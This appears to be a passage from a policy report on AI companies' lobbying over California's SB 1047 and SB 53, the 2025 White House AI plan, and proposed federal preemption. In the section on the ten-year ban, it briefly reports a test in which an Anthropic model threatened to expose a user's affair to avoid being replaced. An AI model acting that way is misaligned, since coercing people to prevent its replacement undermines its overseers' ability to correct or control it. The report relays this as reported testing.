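Some opponents exaggerated what the bill would do. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the incubator Y Combinator, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Markup explained that the claim came from a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Few of the founders were likely to spend $100 million training a model, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to most of them.

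Anthropic agreed with Meta that settled standards did not exist, but unlike Meta it concluded that the law should require every large developer to publish a protocol. Developers would face punishment for lying about their protocols and would share liability if a defect in one contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. An AI developer owes the public more care, it argued, because it can in principle train its system to refuse.

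This approach relies on the threat of a lawsuit after many people have died. The threat deters only a company that expects a court to hold it responsible and expects to have money left to pay. The approach also requires much less of developers than Amodei had proposed in 2023, when he wanted models that failed tests to be kept off the market. Anthropic said it was cautious about fixed rules because its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. The change in position also suited Anthropic because the law would now bind it.

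### Objections to the level of government

OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. In a letter of August 21, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board but did not criticize any of the bill's tests, audits or reports.

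This position is consistent with Altman's testimony, which proposed a federal licensing agency. But Kwon did not repeat Altman's request for licences or mandatory tests. He endorsed three bills in Congress that he said would support a federal AI safety institute, give researchers access to computing, and expand AI education. None of those aims requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal.

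Within days, two former OpenAI employees answered the company in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was "on the table". They noted that Congress could still override California's law if it ever passed its own, and that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. Kwon had quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so moving headquarters would not exempt a company. They did not address the possibility that a company might stop offering its best models to Californians.

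Anthropic also thought that national security risks might be a matter for the federal government, but it differed from OpenAI on timing. In its second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that serious misuse could become possible "in as little as 1-3 years" and that it doubted Congress would act soon enough. OpenAI gave no date, so Newsom could not judge from its letter how risky it might be to wait for Congress.

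### Anthropic's qualified judgement

Anthropic had written in July that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if legislators made all of its proposed changes, but said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding, "we are not certain of this".

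He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He praised it for requiring companies to publish protocols and be honest about them, and for tying a company's liability to the quality of its protocol. He thought the burden on companies like his was manageable. He still worried that allowing court orders before any harm had occurred could lead to overreach, and that auditors might stray from the bill's main safety purposes.

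Amodei wanted flexible rules at first and thought more prescriptive ones might make sense in perhaps two to three years, once developers had learned what worked. He estimated that serious misuse could be possible by then. He called this a dilemma because fast progress made regulation urgent but good rules hard to write. His letter is clear evidence that he thought the risks were urgent, but weaker evidence that he supported this particular law.

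### What employees could tell the state

*A Right to Warn*, the letter employees signed in June, objected that whistleblower law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, but few of the AI risks that worried the employees were illegal. It asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to independent experts. The Assembly's privacy committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with the letter's first paragraphs and recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which legislators added.

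Under the bill's final text, an employee could tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". These provisions also covered smaller models and contractors' staff. The Markup found that Microsoft, Google and Meta said little about them in their long letters. OpenAI said its policy already protected employees who raised concerns.

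Anthropic asked legislators to narrow SB 1047's whistleblower protections. In July it wanted to protect only reports that a company had lied about its safety protocol or failed to follow it, because it feared that broader wording would lead to leaks of trade secrets and spurious complaints. If an employee discovered that a model could help make a weapon, at a company that had honestly followed a weak protocol, SB 1047 would have protected the employee's report to the state, but Anthropic's version would not. The deflation critique is about this kind of information, and Anthropic, the company that spoke most openly about risk, wanted narrower protection for reporting it.

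Kokotajlo, who had signed *A Right to Warn*, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly. The bill's text makes that doubtful. The committee knew of no existing model large enough for the bill to cover, and a report about a smaller model would have needed evidence of a risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

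### How powerful the companies said AI would become

Companies opposing SB 1047 had a reason not to exaggerate AI's capabilities to officials, because a more powerful technology would have seemed to need the bill more. Kwon's letter for OpenAI fits that incentive, comparing AI to "the creation of the telephone or the internet", a much more modest picture than OpenAI's 2023 forecast for the next ten years. He may not have meant the comparison as a forecast, because it also served a legal argument. His next point was that the federal government regulates telephones and the internet.

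Kwon wrote more urgently about competition. He said a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. He cited a July opinion article in The Washington Post in which, by his account, Altman suggested that the country might share AI technology with allies and developing countries to spread democratic values and keep its lead. Kwon saw a role for California in regulating hiring bias and deepfakes and in helping to build data centers and power plants, but OpenAI wanted the state to leave regulation of the most powerful models to the federal government.

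Anthropic made the bolder forecast and linked it to the danger of serious misuse. Amodei's 2023 warning, which was about biological weapons, covered July 2025 to July 2026. The estimate he gave Newsom was for serious misuse more generally and covered August 2025 to August 2027, so its range began about a month later and ended about a year later.

### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

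*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), published in the proceedings of the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

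Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. Most worried that companies would win weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, the charge Altman had faced in 2023. Several described messages that would lower an official's concern. Some executives told policymakers that people who really understood AI were not afraid of it, and some companies selected examples of responsible practice to suggest that the government had less need to intervene. One interviewee said that companies regularly argued against regulation by saying the United States had to win an AI race with China. Kwon made a similar argument that August, but he used it to support federal rules instead of state ones.

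The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample wasn't random, and the interviewers asked only about harmful influence, so the study could not find that companies had improved a policy. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also wrote that many companies supported regulation in public but much less in private. They cited two news reports for this, one of them by Perrigo, so their claim should not count as independent confirmation of the Brussels episode.

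### What insiders told the Senate about AGI

On September 17, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, former insiders testified before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that public perceptions of AI companies differed most from insiders' views on the subject of AGI. She said the leading companies treated building it as "an entirely serious goal". William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher who had co-written the letter to Newsom, thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years. An opinion piece in TIME the following month argued that policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a metaphor.

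If that description is right, many officials underestimated what the companies were trying to build, which is the opposite of what the inflation critique implies. But the description is one commentator's impression, and the senators at the hearing did not fit it. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and that the latest prediction for its arrival was one to three years. Josh Hawley said the witnesses had less of a vested interest than executives in "painting that rosy picture".

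The companies had not hidden their goal of building AGI, which OpenAI states in its mission, but they had been less clear with officials about when they expected to reach it. In May 2023, Altman told this subcommittee that AGI "may take a long time", and 16 months later his former employee gave a far shorter estimate. Altman may have played down what he expected, the two men may have disagreed, or the evidence may have changed in between. The contrast is some evidence that the companies understated AI's capabilities, but it is far from proof.

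The evidence on risk was more concrete. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In August, he and Kokotajlo had written that OpenAI claimed to have "strict internal security controls" despite a major breach. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI made its systems sound safer than they were. But the two men did not say that OpenAI had made this claim to an official, so the case that it understated risk to governments is incomplete. Officials had no easy way to discover such a weakness themselves, and SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models and hire auditors to check those protections.

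Newsom vetoed the bill 12 days after the hearing. He then convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener later introduced SB 53, which built on the companies' voluntary commitments.

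## March 2025: what each company asked of the same White House office

In February 2025, about four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the White House asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all replied. Because they answered the same question from the same office by the same deadline, their replies are easier to compare than their letters about SB 1047, which they wrote to different people at different times while the bill was changing.

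### What the White House asked

The companies were writing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) limited each respondent to one submission of at most 15 pages, due by March 15. Officials wanted actions that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. They cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked on his first day in office, as an example of such requirements. Five days after the notice appeared, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

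Companies could easily tell which answers would be welcome. But the topics officials suggested included "risks, regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards" alongside chips, energy, export controls and intellectual property, so companies were free to discuss the dangers. Officials did not ask when powerful AI would arrive, so any company that gave a date chose to do so.

Each respondent had to approve its submission for public release, so the documents leave out anything the companies' lobbyists asked for in private.

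### Five submissions side by side

Anthropic (2025) sent 10 pages on March 6. A week later, OpenAI sent 15 pages, signed by its vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date as OpenAI's submission and is 12 pages long. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* summarized Microsoft's and Meta's requests, and Platformer quoted Meta's submission. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

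| Company | Capability forecast | Dangers named | Binding duties on developers | Benefits requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US is approaching AGI; no date | Chinese AI; espionage; CBRN and cyber risks in passing | No safety duty requested; opposed state rules on frontier model security | Energy, wider access to chips for friendly countries, fair use of copyrighted works, faster procurement, preemption |
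| Anthropic | Powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of models, chip smuggling | Mandatory tests if evidence shows critical national security risks | 50 gigawatts of power, tighter chip controls, faster procurement |
| Google | "Progress toward" AGI; no date | Misuse, CBRN and cyber risks | None requested; opposed liability for customers' misuse and broad disclosure rules | Energy, lighter export controls, fair use, faster procurement, preemption |
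| Microsoft | None in PYMNTS's summary | Deepfake fraud | Supported laws against deepfake fraud | Power grid, data center permits, government data, worker training |
| Meta | None in the passages Platformer quoted or PYMNTS's summary | Chinese models spreading authoritarian values | Opposed restrictions on open models | Fair use by executive order, no export controls on open models, government use of open models, relief from differing state rules |

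### OpenAI: AGI approaching, safeguards voluntary

Lehane wrote twice that America was approaching AGI, but he did not define the term or say when AGI would arrive. The only year he mentioned near it was 2030, the year by which he said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. Lehane told the White House that people must be free to benefit from "AGI", but OpenAI (2025) used the milder phrase "AI as it advances" in the matching sentence of the public announcement on its website. The difference in wording may mean little.

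To show how fast AI was moving, Lehane set out three principles:

- An AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it.
- The cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The time that computers typically need to beat humans at a new benchmark (a standard test) has fallen from 20 years to five, and then to one or two.

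By itself, the first principle describes diminishing returns. If a tenfold increase in resources adds one step of intelligence, a hundredfold increase adds only two, and each further step requires ten times the resources of the one before. Lehane answered that the economic value of each step grows even faster than its cost. The case for investing hundreds of billions of dollars depends on that claim, which he introduced with "we believe" and did not support with data.

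As an example of the second principle, he said the price per token (a fragment of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At the tenfold yearly rate in his rule, it would have fallen only roughly 20- to 30-fold. The benchmark figures are harder to interpret because researchers may now design tests around tasks that current models can almost do, and none of these figures shows when AGI will arrive.

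Lehane wrote far less about danger. In one item of a list, he mentioned national security risks that frontier models make worse, such as cyber and CBRN risks, and asked the government to give companies tools and classified intelligence to reduce them. He wrote more about the risks of Chinese AI. He warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently released a strong model called R1, to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. He did not mention that OpenAI had recently said in public that its own models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

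Lehane proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership between companies and the Department of Commerce. Companies would help the government stay informed about risks and capabilities, and the government would coordinate technical standards for testing and safeguarding frontier models. Participating companies would get threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule and cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

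In August 2024, Jason Kwon told California that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Seven months later, OpenAI could tell the federal government what to require, and it proposed a voluntary scheme. A company that joined would have been exempt from state rules on frontier model security without taking on a federal safety duty in their place. OpenAI no longer asked for the licensing agency Altman had proposed in 2023. Lehane included among OpenAI's principles that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but he proposed no penalty and no authority to impose one.

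OpenAI's submission does include one duty for AI companies, though it has nothing to do with dangerous models. Lehane suggested requiring them to provide "meaningful amounts of compute" to public universities, so that each state could train workers and build research labs suited to its industries.

### Anthropic: a dated forecast and a conditional duty

Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and, more firmly, that such technology "will be built during this Administration", which was due to end in January 2029. On its website, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic therefore stated the early date more firmly to the public than to the White House, the reverse of what OpenAI did with the word AGI.

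Anthropic also said what it meant by powerful AI: a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital tool available to a person at a computer, work independently on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The company compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Parts of the definition are vague, since Nobel winners do many things besides solve problems, but officials could compare later systems with it more easily than with Lehane's AGI, which had no definition to compare them with.

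Anthropic reported that tests of its own model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, showed "concerning improvements" in the model's capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. The company said it had validated these findings in voluntary exercises with the US and British AI safety institutes. It had also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic added that R1 did not itself have capabilities that threatened national security, but it worried that a later model that answered such questions as readily might have them, and that anyone could download it.

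Anthropic's request was weaker than its warning. The company wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for those risks. The government would first need to be able to produce and judge that evidence. Anthropic asked it to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, obtain classified computing facilities, and hire people who understood both AI and national security.

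This is a sensible order of work for a government with little testing capacity, but Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough to trigger the duty, or whether its findings about Claude already counted. It also asked only that developers run tests, whereas in 2023 Amodei had wanted the law to stop companies from releasing models that failed them. Anthropic urged the administration to "encourage" companies to disclose how they developed, tested and secured their models. Amodei later explained that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter laws.

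Anthropic also left things out. Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the submission contains nothing as direct about AI escaping human control. The closest passage is a request for a government study of security measures that might ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which act with a lot of independence. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic did not ask for preemption.

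### Google, Microsoft and Meta had little to say about AGI

Google's submission suggests that AI companies in general were not urging officials to prepare for imminent transformative AI. Google owns one of the leading laboratories, but it mentioned AGI only once, on the tenth page, without a date or a definition. It wrote that rapid advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", showed the need for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security. It then asked officials to identify capabilities that could threaten national security and to work with industry on safeguards, so the mention of AGI supported a request for security work rather than for power lines or subsidies.

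Google gave a different reason for urgency. It said that the computing needed to train AI had historically doubled every six months and that the amount needed to run it would grow by orders of magnitude. At those rates, there would be a power shortage if AI became very popular, whether or not it became transformative.

Google also wrote that AI policy had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. This is the clearest example in the five submissions of a company trying to make officials less worried. Google still accepted that the risks were real, but it did not want them to justify duties on developers. It thought it "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models for CBRN and cyber risks, and it wanted NIST to lead on voluntary tests and on guidelines for scaling up models responsibly.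 It also asked the government to keep existing limits on how national security agencies use AI.

Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", because a developer often cannot see or control how a customer uses its model. Platformer pointed out that Google would then not be responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google's reasoning works for a hospital that deploys a model badly, because the hospital controls the deployment. It works less well for a model's refusal to explain pathogens, because the developer builds that refusal into the model, as Anthropic had argued in 2024.

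Microsoft and Meta made no forecast of powerful AI in the parts of their submissions that the press reported, though a short summary could easily omit one. Their known arguments do not depend on one. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft stressed that it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. That May, Microsoft's president told senators in *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025) that AI could become the most useful tool ever invented, and compared it to electricity, machine tools and digital computing. Those technologies remade the economy, so Smith was predicting a transformation, but Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to illustrate how slowly such changes arrive.

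Meta presented DeepSeek as the urgent concern. It wrote that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies set the global standard. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention researchers' use of its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

Some respondents that stressed how fast AI was advancing had no AI models to sell. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told the same office that AI had advanced at "breakneck pace" and that the advances during Trump's term would be even greater. This forecast was more direct than Google's. An official who concluded from these submissions that AGI was imminent had probably read one from Anthropic, OpenAI or an advocacy group.

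### What the companies used urgency to request

Of the five companies, Anthropic tied its forecast most closely to its requests. It projected that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it asked the government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts for AI by then, enough to train ten such models at once. By comparison, Google cited a projection that AI data centers would add nearly 40 gigawatts of demand worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic also wanted the Census Bureau to ask about AI in its surveys of businesses and of how Americans spend their time, and officials to study how AI might change the tax base. These measures would do little to benefit an AI company, but they would be useful if millions of jobs are about to change.

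Anthropic's requests on chips also relied on its forecast, because denying China advanced chips for two years matters far more if the most important AI systems will appear in that time. Anthropic asked for controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China. It also wanted closer review of smaller orders. Under a Biden-era rule, buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they could host a data center with more than 50,000 American chips.

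The other companies wanted looser controls where controls would cost them business. Google, which rents out computing power, complained that the Biden-era rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted strict limits on China but more countries in the most favored group, with no cap on how much computing power those countries could buy. Meta, which gives its models away, opposed export controls on open models. Anthropic sold neither chips nor downloadable models, so the controls it recommended would have cost it less than they cost others. Each company's view of national security therefore fitted its business, though this does not make Anthropic's argument wrong.

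OpenAI's most dramatic claim was about copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lacked fair use (the legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying), "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would lose immediately if AI companies had to pay for their data. The claim does not depend on AGI being close. Anthropic, which gave the earliest date, did not raise copyright, while Google and Meta asked for fair use without predicting when AGI would arrive.

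Government purchasing offered the most direct commercial benefit. Anthropic proposed that agencies find every task where federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. Lehane complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice, and suggested a faster route for companies whose models ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. Google wanted the government to "mandate" open data standards across federal cloud systems, which would make it easier for agencies to leave established suppliers. Like OpenAI in its university computing proposal, Google was willing to request a binding rule when the rule did not concern the safety of its models.

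On energy, Lehane proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the law that created the interstate highways, and special zones where developers could avoid some environmental review. He also wanted the government to use emergency production powers to put data centers ahead of other buyers of turbines and transformers. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office about energy again that October.

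Google made nearly all the same kinds of request as OpenAI but mentioned AGI only once, without saying when it might arrive. PYMNTS reported that Amazon asked for faster approval of nuclear power and transmission lines, and its summary included no forecast of powerful AI from the company. Competition with China was enough to justify most of the companies' requests. This is some evidence against the version of the inflation critique in which AGI overrides every other argument, because most of these companies seem to have been able to ask for public help without it.

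### Ten thousand comments and six labels

In April 2025, the government released the full collection of responses. There were 10,068 after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that gathered them. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), analyzes the collection.

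They read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, 5 from smaller ones, 4 from venture capital investors, 6 from industry associations, 3 from other large companies, and 11 from academic and advocacy groups. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to classify every response. Gemini recorded what kind of organization or person had written and chose the two labels that best described the writer's outlook from this list:

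- accelerationist, who wants speed and fewer rules;
- responsible AI advocate, who stresses fairness and accountability;
- open AI innovator, who supports open models and data;
- safety advocate, who wants to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks;
- public interest AI, for those concerned with rights and public welfare;
- national security hawk, who sees AI as a strategic asset.

Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo before choosing Gemini, which was cheaper. The two models agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of writer and about 85 percent on outlook. The researchers then improved the instructions to reduce errors. Gemini discarded 485 responses that lacked usable policy content, such as a plea to build data centers in Utah, which left 9,583. If the models had still disagreed on outlook as often as before, the choice of model would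 have changed that label on more than 1,400 of those responses. The two models could also misread a comment in the same way, so their agreement does not show that the labels were accurate.

Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies emphasized American leadership, national security and innovation, and generally preferred minimal regulation. AI laboratories, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to be accelerationist, while older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. Civil society groups put more weight on trust, civil liberties, copyright and preventing harm, and were more open to rules to reduce AI's risks.

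This matches the companies' own submissions, but the contrast between industry and civil society is less clear than it sounds, because the "civil society" category included individual members of the public, government bodies, JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. Carvão and colleagues also call the responses "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but they came only from people who cared enough to write, so they aren't representative.

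The study's method is poorly suited to detecting what a company left out. Gemini had to choose two labels, so it could label a company an accelerationist and a national security hawk whether the company devoted one line to biological weapons or never mentioned them. A company that described biological weapons at length as a threat from foreign adversaries might also get the hawk label, because the instructions associated words such as "adversary" and "emerging threats" with that outlook. The labels didn't record whether a writer expected AGI by a particular year or distinguish voluntary tests from mandatory ones. The study can show that safety was rarely a company's main theme, but showing that companies concealed a danger would require knowing what else they believed.

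### Did the companies hide the danger or suit their audience?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier, which is some evidence of what they believed. OpenAI had also just told the public that its models might soon help novices with biological threats. But it told the White House that AGI was approaching and barely mentioned what could go wrong. If OpenAI still held the view Altman signed in 2023, Lehane gave officials only the part of it that supported the company's requests.

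Alternatively, the companies may simply have answered the question. The White House had asked how to preserve dominance and remove burdens, and it had recently revoked the previous government's main AI policy as burdensome. A company that used its 15 pages to request a licensing agency would probably have wasted them. Even Anthropic adapted; Platformer observed that it used the word "safety" only in connection with the AI Safety Institute and presented AI's risks as matters of national security.

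Platformer also found the word once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. Its figure for OpenAI is too low, since Lehane used it three times, once in the institute's name and twice about standards and foreign regulators. The count is a poor measure of substance, because Anthropic hardly used the word and still described a growing biological weapons risk in its own model.

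Writing for the White House explains the tone of the submissions better than it explains what they left out. Officials had listed risks among the possible topics. Anthropic's ten-page submission discussed biological weapons. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opened by describing METR's work as testing AI for capabilities that could pose "catastrophic risks to public safety and national security". METR is a research nonprofit and had no products to protect, but its example shows that a respondent could raise the subject politely. Respondents also had room to discuss risks. Google left three pages unused and spent more than half a page defending a procedure for challenging mistaken patents, and Lehane included changes to college savings accounts.

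Nor did OpenAI's opposition to rules like SB 1047 begin with the new administration, since Kwon had written his letter while Biden was president.

OpenAI's biological warning was public, so it would still be too strong to say that the company hid the danger. Lehane may also not have shared the fears of the company's researchers. He said around that time that the biggest risk might be missing out on the opportunity. But an official who relied on OpenAI's submission would have learned that AGI was approaching without learning that OpenAI thought its own models might soon help people make biological weapons. That official would have been just as misinformed whether Lehane left the warning out to avoid regulation, to please the White House, or because he did not think it important.

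## May 2025 to May 2026: state laws, federal preemption and campaign money

Two months after OpenAI told the White House that AGI was approaching, Altman gave senators a rough date for it and opposed the kind of government approval he had asked for in 2023. Over the next year, Congress considered blocking state AI laws, three state legislatures passed laws on frontier models, and AI executives and investors put tens of millions of dollars into elections. Companies now had to take positions on specific measures, though several left much of that work to trade groups and lobbyists.

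### Altman returns to the Senate

Sam Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said OpenAI was "now confident" that the field would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office. He conceded that AGI was "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He also made a forecast for each year from 2025 to 2027, using a weaker verb each time. He wrote that OpenAI "will" release tools in 2025 that handle sophisticated software engineering, AI "may" unlock a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026, and AI-powered robotics "could" take over routine physical tasks in 2027.

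He wrote much less about danger. He wrote that AGI's capabilities would "create new risk areas" but named none of them, and he offered OpenAI's own testing as the response. His main request was for chips, energy and data centers, and he asked for no binding rule.

Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, mocked SB 1047 as a "California DMV for AI model registration", then asked how harmful it would be for the country to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing. Altman had suggested licensing or registration in 2023, and GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* described his answer as a striking reversal.

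Cruz's wording invited that answer, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had learned more about how the world works. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses, executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

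Altman's change of position on regulation between 2023 and 2025 is hard to explain given his forecasts. In 2023 he wanted licensing as AI approached AGI, which he thought might take a long time. By 2025 he expected AGI within four years, which should have made licensing more urgent, but he now thought requiring prior approval would be a disaster. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a very different mood in Washington. Brad Smith of Microsoft also warned against "pre-approval requirements".

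### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that companies would struggle to comply with "50 different sets of regulation" and that he wanted one light-touch federal framework. Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without creating a federal framework to replace them. Under the Senate version, states that accepted part of a new $500 million broadband fund would have had to comply with the ban or risk losing their share of a much larger fund.

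Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* noted that the ban went further than most of the companies had requested in March, when OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption along with some kind of national framework. Meta worked hardest for the ban. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called it a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the ban.

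Other companies were less visible. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. If the report is right, Microsoft was privately seeking preemption, which it had not requested in its public March submission to the White House. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that companies all wanted preemption but avoided asking for it directly because it might look greedy. That is one person's account, and it does not fit Anthropic.

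Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times in June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He said that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, while "in 10 years, all bets are off", as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He also described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user canceled a plan to replace the model. Instead of a ban, he wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and reduce risks, and he was willing to let such a law supersede state laws.

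Altman drew a different lesson from the speed of progress. He said on a podcast that he still thought some regulation was necessary, but that technology could overtake a rule that took years to write. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, but not to stop every state from responding for ten years, because the ban would itself have been a rigid rule about a fast-changing technology.

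On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

### California's second attempt

Senator Wiener's new California bill, SB 53, was a transparency law that required much less than SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described it as taking "a very light-touch approach". The main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to:

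- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law let companies choose their own safety standards and did not let the state block a model. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top group. They had also narrowed the definitions of some incidents that companies must report. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counted only if it led to death or injury.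 If a foreign government stole a company's most dangerous model, this provision would not require the company to tell California until someone was hurt.

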